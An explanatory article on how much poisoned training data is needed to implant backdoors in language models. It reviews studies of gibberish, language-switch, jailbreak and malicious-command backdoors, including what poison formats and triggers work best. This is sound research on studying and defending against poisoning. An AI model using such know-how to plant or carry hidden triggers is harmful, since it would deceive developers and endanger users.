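# How much poisoned data it takes to implant a behavior in a language model: measuring and extrapolating the dose

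## What is a dose of poisoned data, and what counts as a response?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds documents to a machine-learning model's training data, or alters documents already there, so that the model learns a behavior its developers did not intend. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, might learn to produce bursts of nonsense or to answer requests it should refuse. In terms borrowed from toxicology, the amount of poisoned data is the dose, and the implanted behavior is the response.

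### How developers train a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Even small models have hundreds of millions of them. In each step of training, a program compares the model's predictions for a batch of text with the actual next tokens, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more likely.

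Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Much of the text comes from the public internet. Developers filter out duplicates and harmful content, but there is too much text for people to read it all.

A pretrained model continues text well but does little else reliably, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a model that operates a computer's command line, and they fine-tuned it in a common order. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass an automatic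 check. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, happens during these later stages. A behavior that an attacker plants during pretraining must therefore survive them to reach users.

Larger models are usually trained on more text, and poisoning experiments depend heavily on how much more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. They concluded that when the number of parameters doubles, the number of training tokens should double too. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers now call training at about that ratio Chinchilla-optimal.

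The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from a formula for prediction error, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a developer who increases N must reduce D. The fitted values of α and β are nearly equal. When they are equal, the error is smallest at D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which is the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that B ≈ 2.85A and α ≈ 0.35 give the ratio of 20.

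Developers often ignore the rule on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Model size and dataset size can therefore vary separately, even though many experiments increase them together.

### Poisoned examples, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned example is a training item that an attacker has placed or altered. The most studied use of poisoned examples is to implant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the attack in nearly the same way in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, and calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern".

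In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used poisoned data to implant a harmless behavior in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took the model partway through its pretraining and continued training it on ordinary text mixed with poisoned text. In the poisoned items, an English passage switched to German after a fixed phrase. The trained model continued English prompts in German if they contained the phrase, and in English otherwise.

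They chose German for practical reasons. Anyone can check which language a text is in, and a more capable model gets no unfair advantage on the test. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is awkward to study right after pretraining, because the model will continue harmful text even without the trigger. Researchers have to give the model safety training before they can see whether the trigger makes a difference.

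### Measuring the response

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the implanted behavior. If the model responds in German to 240 of 300 English prompts containing the trigger phrase, the ASR is 80%.

ASR alone cannot identify a backdoor, since a model that answered everything in German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore report two more figures. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger, and it measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs all three to be high. Hu and colleagues added a control that every such study should have. They gave the triggered prompts to models trained without poisoned data, and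 those models never produced the implanted behavior.

Some studies use a looser measure of success. Hu and colleagues use Pass@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 sampled answers shows the behavior, because a deployed system meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a fair measure of danger, but it gives much higher figures than ordinary ASR, so the two do not belong on the same curve. For example, if each answer independently had a 2% chance of showing the behavior, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%.

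Gibberish requires a different measure, perplexity, which is based on how improbable each token of a text is under a model. It equals exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pᵢ), where T is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token. If each token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, the same as for a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens.

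In their largest experiments, Souly and colleagues implanted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. They collected the model's continuations of 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and took the difference in average perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success, judging by eye that the text had degraded by that point. The exact cutoff mattered little here, since the successful runs ended with rises above 200. But a rise of 400 does not mean the backdoor is twice as strong as one with a rise of 200, and neither number can be converted into an attack success rate.

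### From dose to response

A dose-response relationship, in the words of EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes how "the likelihood and severity of adverse health effects" depend on exposure to an agent. The response usually rises with the dose. Its shape varies with the agent, the effect and the subject, so one chemical can have one curve for weight loss and another for death. Here is an invented example for a backdoor:

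| Dose (number of poisoned documents) | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 400 | 88% |
| 800 | 90% |
| 1,600 | 90% |

These numbers form an S-shaped curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again at a maximum of 90%. The curve can be summarized by its ED50, the dose that gives half the maximum effect. Half of 90% is 45%, which is midway between the responses at 100 and 200 documents, so a straight line between those two points puts the ED50 at 150 documents. On a logarithmic dose scale, which toxicologists generally prefer, the midpoint is about 141. Nobody tested a dose between 100 and 200, so the estimate depends on which scale is used.

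ED50 can also mean the dose at which half of the subjects respond at all. For poisoning, a subject is one training run, in which a model is trained once with one random seed (the number that determines random choices such as the order of the data). An average ASR of 50% could come from ten runs that each half-learned the backdoor, or from five that learned it perfectly and five that learned nothing. The average doesn't show which occurred, and the difference matters to a developer who will train only one model.

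The 0% in the second row of the table, for 25 documents, means only that the test found no effect, not that the dose is safe. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide to statistics for biologists, points out that conventional significance tests can provide evidence against the absence of an effect but never for it. *Missing data as data* explains a rule of thumb for how large the true rate could still be. If an event fails to occur in n independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. Zero successes on 300 prompts is therefore consistent with an ASR of up to about 1%.

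That 1% applies to a single trained model. Predicting what the dose would do to the next model requires counting outcomes across several training runs, which are expensive. Souly and colleagues trained three models for each combination of model size, dataset size and dose, and saw no successful backdoor at 100 documents. But if a dose implanted the backdoor in 63% of runs, three runs in a row would still fail about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three failures alone exclude very little. The same problem is well known in toxicology. In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) note that studies with small groups or insensitive methods tend to report higher "no effect" doses than better studies do, which makes a substance look safer.

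### How far the comparison goes

| Toxicology | Data poisoning |
|---|---|
| Substance | Type of poison: its design, trigger and behavior |
| Dose | Count of poisoned examples or tokens, or their share of the data |
| Body size | Model size or dataset size |
| Animal | Training run |
| Exposure schedule | Position of the poison in training |
| Symptom | Implanted behavior, measured by ASR |

The dose row could use any of several units. In the gibberish experiments, the same 250 poisoned documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Toxicologists face a similar choice between milligrams and milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and they generally divide by weight. Experiments have to determine whether dividing by dataset size is right for poisoning. Counting documents is also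 imprecise because their length can vary. Anthropic, the AI company that ran these experiments with two British institutes, observes that an attacker sure of getting one web page into the data could make the page longer.

The comparison is useful because EPA assessors routinely reason from high doses to low ones and from animals to people, and anyone who wants to apply results from small language models to the largest ones has to take the same two steps.

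The comparison with a chemical dose fails in at least two ways. First, an attacker designs a poisoned document to work and can revise it if it doesn't, while a chemical's properties are fixed. Any measured dose therefore belongs to one design, and a better design may need less poisoned data. Second, the attacker wants the poisoned model to appear normal, so clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy have no close counterpart in the study of ordinary pollutants.

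The other difference favors the researcher, who can retrain a model from the same starting point, changing only the dose, and then test it on thousands of prompts with and without the trigger. The model serves as its own control, in a way that no rat or person can for a toxicologist. Retraining is cheap for small models but close to unaffordable for the ones people most want to know about. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models for the gibberish experiments, none larger than 13 billion parameters, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

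### Why the number matters

If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, such as the 0.1% assumed in earlier experiments, then larger datasets make it harder. For a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, that share is 1.4 billion poisoned tokens, or more than 800,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They concluded that an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, because 250 sufficed at every model size they tried. In that case, a larger dataset gives developers no protection, and it may even help the attacker by providing more places to hide a document.

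The number of poisoned documents needed to implant a behavior also determines how much a data filter has to catch. If 300 surviving documents are enough to implant a backdoor, a filter has to catch more than 70% of the poisoned documents when an attacker plants 1,000, and more than 99% when the attacker plants 30,000. Those 30,000 documents would make up less than 0.004% of Chinchilla's data, so under the fixed-share assumption the attack would fail even without a filter. Catching 99% is a demanding target, given NIST's warning that detecting poisoned data within a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

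## Is the dose the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data?

Researchers long stated the dose of poison as a percentage, and many still do. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, though they reported that poisoning could also work at 0.001%. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on backdoors as mostly using poisoning rates of 5% or lower.

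A percentage is a natural unit if the attacker controls a particular source. Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia to argue that poisoning 0.1% of the training data was practical. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for an open model called OLMo, so an attacker could poison nearly 0.3% of that data through Wikipedia alone. But at 0.001%, an attacker needs about 70 documents of 1,680 tokens each for a dataset of 12 billion tokens and about 1,550 for one of 260 billion, so anyone who thinks in percentages will conclude that larger datasets are harder to poison.

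Theory also supported this conclusion. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) supposed that the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly. They conjectured that, with a training set of N examples, no defense can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones, because beyond that number a random draw of n examples will probably include some poison and the learner can't get the clean sample it needs. One known defense comes close to this limit by splitting the data into many parts, training a separate model on each and taking a majority vote, so that an added example can corrupt only one vote. If n is 1,000, a dataset of a million examples could tolerate on the order of 1,000 poisoned ones, and one of ten million could tolerate 10,000.

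Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple classification problems. They also cite an earlier result that a defender can defeat the poisoning whenever the amount of poison grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed number of documents doesn't grow, so it should become harmless in a large enough dataset. However, the theory is about inputs whose correct answer can be learned from clean data, and clean data contain no examples of an attacker's secret trigger. The theory is also about what the best defense could achieve, such as training thousands of separate models and letting them vote, which language model developers do not do.

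### Pretraining with a fixed number of documents

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues published a direct test using the gibberish backdoor. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every version with three seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

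The attack succeeded for every combination with 250 or 500 documents, and for none with 100. Multiplying the number of documents by their average length of 1,680 tokens, and dividing by the size of the dataset, gives the share of poisoned data in each case:

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share with 100 documents (attack failed) | Share with 250 documents (attack succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
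| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0008% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

The share of poisoned data does not determine whether an attack succeeds, since no percentage separates the successes from the failures. In the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed at a share of 0.0028% but succeeded at 0.0018%, because the lower share came from more poisoned documents in a larger dataset. The 2-billion-parameter model shows the same reversal. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the headline contrast between the smallest and largest models because they hold model size fixed.

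Souly and colleagues also tested the models during training. At any fraction of the way through, models with the same total dose had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. The largest model, however, had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model trained on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The backdoor still appeared at similar points in training. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results for all combinations of model size and data amount overlapped throughout training.

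### Varying the clean data separately

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran two cheaper checks. For the first, they returned to the switch from English to German in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. All these runs were equally long, so the final models trained at higher rates had also seen more poisoned examples, and comparing only those models could not separate the effect of the rate from that of the number. They therefore plotted the ASR against the number of poisoned examples seen so far. To reach a given number, a run at 0.1% has to go through 50 times as much data as a run at 5%. At the same number, the ASR was nearly the same for all rates, apart from an effect of packing many poisoned examples into one batch.

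Souly and colleagues ran the second check in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the ASR still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and added a version with the switch to German. In that version, the ASR passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, where they ran most doses only once because of the cost. The equations they fitted to the fine-tuning results depend only very weakly on dataset size.

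In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues added one example of the model refusing a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. Only the unrelated data, ordinary harmless instructions, grew a hundredfold. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data do not dilute the poison, but it did not test the effect of a hundred times as many refusals.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar pattern with a different backdoor, whose poisoned examples contained no harmful text. About 50 poisoned examples were enough in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. This is a useful replication by a separate team, but they too matched the number of refusals to the number of poisoned examples.

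*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to filling the gap. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to take a hidden malicious action while using software tools. Their clean examples showed the same kinds of task without the trigger or the action. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, and neither did the runs with exactly 750 in which poison made up 49% of the data.

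Pallakonda and colleagues also state that the success rate shows no steady trend when runs are grouped by share, but that claim is too strong. The rate rises from 0 of 18 runs at shares below 15% to 4 of 4 at shares above 65%, with one dip in between. Some upward trend was inevitable, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so a higher share usually meant more poisoned examples. The failures at high shares are better evidence that the dose is the number of poisoned examples than the absence of a trend would be.

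In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behavior, and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples largely determined whether it kept the behavior to triggered prompts. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors were triggered by mistake on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. A study that reported only the ASR would have missed the effect of the ratio.

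### Why the count might matter more

The usual explanation is that clean text never contains a novel trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the lesson of the poisoned examples. A small calculation makes this more precise. Suppose that k training examples show the implanted behavior after a certain kind of prompt, that m examples show normal behavior after the same kind of prompt, and that the model gives the implanted behavior a probability p. Training tries to minimize

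−k ln p − m ln(1 − p),

and the minimum is at p = k/(k + m).

With a novel trigger, m is zero, so the best value of p is 1 however much other text the dataset contains. The number of poisoned examples still matters because each one changes the parameters only slightly, and too few leave the model far from that optimum. If m is not zero, the best value of p is a share of the examples with that kind of prompt, not of the whole dataset. A larger dataset therefore protects the model only to the extent that it adds examples that contradict the poison.

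*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests the second case. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with an answer from a consistent false rule. Here k equals m, so p should be one half. When the two answers were equally long, the models gave the correct one 47% to 49% of the probability. A false rule constructed differently did somewhat worse, for reasons he could not identify. He did not vary the number of examples in this comparison, so it confirms the formula at only one point.

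The calculation also assumes that a model has room to learn everything it sees, which is not always true. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text that did not contradict them. When the biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. It began to learn them once their share rose above 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. In their account, a small model reduces its overall error most by storing what comes up most often, so it stores few of the biographies when their share is below a critical level.

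Share mattered more than count here, but the result probably has little bearing on simple backdoors, because the biographies held 1.6 million separate facts and "produce gibberish after this phrase" is a single rule. An attacker who wanted to implant a large body of false information in a small model might face the same limit.

### When clean data contradict the poison

The dose could plausibly depend on share when the poison is in preference data. To make a model helpful and harmless, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most of the pairs train the reward model to score the harmless answer higher, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants.

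Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested such an attack on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They added a trigger to the prompt in a random selection of the comparisons and swapped the labels, so that the harmful answer appeared to be preferred. The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the language model. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73% to about 43%. In language models of both sizes they tried, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor emerged only when they poisoned about 5% of the data.

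People have often quoted that 5% as a required share, but Rando and Tramèr never varied the size of the dataset, so the requirement could instead be a fixed number of examples, about 2,100. They did report one result that favors the share. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran the reinforcement learning over it twice, the backdoor worked, but less well than with 5% and a single pass, even though the language model had met more poisoned prompts (about 2,550 rather than 2,100). This evidence is suggestive at most, since a second pass over the same prompts may well teach less than new ones.

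*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison in later work on the same dataset. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Implanting a backdoor required poisoning 4% to 5% of the data when the examples were chosen at random, and 0.5% when the most influential ones were chosen. The researchers then swapped labels without adding a trigger, so that the clean pairs directly contradicted the poisoned ones. This attack required poisoning 50% of the data with random examples, or 25% with selected ones, so removing the trigger raised the dose at least tenfold. The 50% also fits the formula, because at that point there are as many swapped pairs as clean ones and the dataset as a whole favors neither kind of answer.

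Contradiction matters a great deal, but it can't be the whole reason preference data need so much poison. The backdoor attacks used a trigger that the clean pairs never contained, yet they still took around 2,000 randomly chosen examples, compared with 50 to 90 in the GPT-3.5 experiments. The model may generalize from untriggered prompts to triggered ones, so that the clean pairs contradict the poison indirectly. The training method may also contribute. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained by DPO with 10% poisoned pairs learned to rank the attacker's answer higher on nearly all of those pairs, but the ASR on new prompts stayed limited. The paper suggests that DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another without necessarily making the preferred answer likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) also reports weak effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5%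 in open-ended answers after poisoning 200 of 2,000 pairs.

None of these preference experiments varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned pairs fixed. They show that preference training can require a large dose, but not whether that dose is best measured as the number of poisoned pairs or as their share of the data.

False facts raise the same problem, because a pretrained model may already have learned the truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that implanting a false fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and that less plausible facts needed more. That is at least eight times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. The difference is consistent with earlier clean data making implantation harder, although the behavior and the training also differed.

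### How constant is the number?

Toxicologists have a formula that helps here. To convert a dose D₁ for an animal of weight W₁ into an equivalent dose D₂ for one of weight W₂, they can write

D₂ = D₁ × (W₂/W₁)^b.

A person who weighs 70 kg is 280 times as heavy as a 250-gram rat. If b is 1, equal doses per kilogram have equal effects, so a 10 mg dose in the rat is equivalent to 2,800 mg in the person. If b is 0, only the total amount matters, and the equivalent dose is still 10 mg. Regulators often set b to 3/4 when they convert doses from animals to people, which gives about 680 mg. Dividing by weight makes sense for a chemical that spreads through the whole body, but less sense for one that acts where it touches, such as an acid on the skin.

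For poisoning, W is the size of the dataset, so b is 1 if the share matters and 0 if the count does. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. The smallest effective dose was always between 100 and 250 documents, so it grew by a factor of 2.5 at most, and b is at most ln 2.5/ln 43, or about 0.24. That is well below 1, which rules out a fixed share, but the required number of documents could still grow with the dataset. If b were 0.24, it would rise by about 75% for every tenfold increase in data, and three dose levels are too few to distinguish that from a constant count.

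The bound is also less reliable than it looks because it treats each success or failure as certain. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples, changing only the seed, and got attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Three seeds per dose are too few to locate a boundary precisely if outcomes near it vary that much.

A more serious difficulty is that model size and data volume mostly rose together. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, and extra clean text may dilute the poison a little. If these two effects cancelled out, the required number would look constant only along the Chinchilla-optimal path. The runs with half and double data separate the effects, but they span only a fourfold range of dataset size, so the same reasoning limits b only to 0.66 or less. For a model of fixed size, the pretraining runs therefore exclude a fixed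 share by a much smaller margin. The Pythia and fine-tuning checks cover wider ranges and suggest that b is near zero. In some fine-tuning settings b might be negative, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, provided there is a minimum number of poisoned ones.

This matters because developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The from-scratch experiments used at most 40 tokens per parameter, so applying the 250-document figure to a small model trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter is an extrapolation. A larger model may learn faster, which could offset any dilution, but a small model would not have that advantage.

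## How much does the dose depend on the trigger and the behavior?

A dose of 250 poisoned documents implanted a gibberish backdoor, but making a model run a malicious command or state a false fact takes different documents, and the dose may be very different.

### Relative potency

Toxicologists call one substance more potent than another if a smaller dose of it has the same effect. Relative potency is the ratio of two doses with equal effects. If reaching an ASR of 50% takes 100 documents of poison A but 400 of poison B, then A is four times as potent as B at that ASR.

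One number is enough only if the ratio is the same at every level of response. Plotted against the logarithm of the dose, the two curves then have the same shape and lie a fixed distance apart, and toxicologists call them parallel. A common formula for an S-shaped curve is

R = M × d^h / (d^h + ED50^h),

where R is the response, d is the dose, M is the maximum response and h is the steepness. Here are three invented poisons, all with a maximum of 100% and with doses in documents:

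| Poison | Steepness h | Dose for 10% ASR | Dose for 50% ASR | Dose for 90% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| B | 2 | 133 | 400 | 1,200 |
| C | 1 | 44 | 400 | 3,600 |

A is four times as potent as B at every response level. Compared with C, A is 1.3 times as potent at a 10% response, four times at 50% and 12 times at 90%, so no single ratio describes the difference. If C's response leveled off at 30%, no amount of C would match the response to 100 documents of A.

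Estimating relative potency therefore requires testing each poison at several doses. Most poisoning studies compare behaviors at one dose. This shows which poison is stronger at that dose, but not how much more of the weaker one an attacker would need for the same effect.

### Two triggers at the same dose

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers for the same behavior, running a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and made 0.1% of those tokens poison. They then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents.

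One trigger was a rare string of symbols that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which someone at that company might type without any help from the attacker.

Each trigger was tested on about 1,000 prompts, with 32 answers sampled for each prompt. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured at the end of the whole training process, with the range across runs in brackets. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contain the command, which is an ordinary ASR.

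| Parameters | Ordinary string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers, although the ranges for the smaller models are very wide. The ordinary string worked much better than the other trigger at every size. It also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model had a Pass@32 of 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones, so it had learned the general pattern.

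The trigger may not explain the whole gap, because the test prompts differed too. The rare string appeared in routine tasks such as checking files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any request to download or install something. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. Control models trained without poison show that the prompts alone can't cause the behavior, but the setup prompts could make a weakly learned association easier to bring out. Putting the rare string into setup requests would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include that test.

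### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The poisoned documents behind those figures stated a rule in ordinary prose, as a manual or a changelog might. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrated the behavior with a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. At the same 0.1% rate, the demonstrations were far less effective. With the ordinary string in the 4-billion-parameter model, demonstrations produced a Pass@32 of 3.2% and a Pass@1 of 0.1%, compared with 92.7% and 50.9% for stated rules. With the rare string, the demonstrations had almost no effect at any model size.

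They suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a stated rule teaches something closer to a fact, which those conversations never correct. This is plausible, but they matched the two datasets only on number of tokens. The stated rules came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in 20. If they used each combination of topic and style once, there were about 500,000 documents with stated rules and 200,000 with demonstrations, so the greater number and variety of documents may also have helped the stated rules.

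These results leave the relative potency of stated rules and demonstrations very uncertain. Calculating it requires the dose of stated rules that gives the same 3.2% as the demonstrations. The only other dose of stated rules tested with this model and trigger was 250 documents, which had no effect. The matching dose therefore lies somewhere between 250 and 500,000 documents, so stated rules could be anywhere from slightly more potent than demonstrations to 2,000 times as potent.

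### Lower doses and the effect of 32 tries

For the rare string, Hu and colleagues did test lower doses in the 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run at each:

| Poisoning rate | Documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 20.0% in the top row comes from the most successful of the three runs that averaged 10.5%, so this comparison exaggerates the drop to the lower doses.

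The response rate is higher at the lowest dose (0.07%) than at the middle one (0.04%), which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The small counts support this explanation, since those rates are about 22 and 13 of 32,000 answers (32 for each of 1,000 prompts). The same two models never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but we can't tell from these data how it changes between 2,500 and 50,000 documents.

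The choice of measure also changes the shape of the curve. When the dose fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, Pass@32 fell by a factor of 25 and Pass@1 by a factor of about 100. Thirty-two tries can multiply a small rate by up to 32, but they increase a high rate by a much smaller factor. Pass@32 was 20 times Pass@1 at the two lower doses, but less than twice Pass@1 for the ordinary string at 0.1%.

Neither Pass@1 nor Pass@32 can be calculated from the other. If every answer had the same 3.96% chance of containing the command, 73% of the prompts (1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32) would have produced it at least once. The observed figure was 20.0%, because the successes were concentrated on certain prompts, where about one answer in five contained the command. The formula gives only the highest possible Pass@32 for a given Pass@1.

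Some further single runs trained the smaller models on less data, roughly the Chinchilla-optimal amount. In all five runs with 250 documents, the final agent never produced the command. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain an eighth as many tokens as the dose that was enough for gibberish. The conflict with the gibberish result is therefore less direct than it seems. The 2,500 documents in the table total about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the gibberish dose, but led to the command in less than 0.1% of answers.

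The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the most puzzling result with the rare string. Pass@32 was 20.8% in a single run with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens. With about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, it averaged 4.0% across three runs, the best of which reached 9.4%. The extra clean text may have diluted the poison or worn away its effect, or the single run may have been lucky. Until someone repeats that run, these results can't support a dose-response curve for this trigger.

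### Four behaviors at 0.1%

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then made them into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They implanted four behaviors in separate models, each at a poisoning rate of 0.1%:

| Behavior | Trigger | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
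| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private information | Yes | Share of the prompt repeated, taking the best of several answers | More than a hand-written attack got from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that an automatic classifier marks unsafe | No consistent increase |
| Favoring a product or a false claim | No | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer is the more probable one | Consistent shift toward the attacker's answer |

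A behavior counted as persistent if it differed measurably from an unpoisoned model's after all the training. This test shows only whether an effect exists, so it can't rank the three behaviors that passed.

Although the poison failed on harmful requests, the trigger still changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn anything more complicated. Another possible explanation is that safety training teaches the opposite of this poison but does nothing to discourage gibberish after a strange phrase. The behavior is not hard to implant in general, since about 50 examples were enough in *The 'Sure' Trap*, where the poison was added during fine-tuning.

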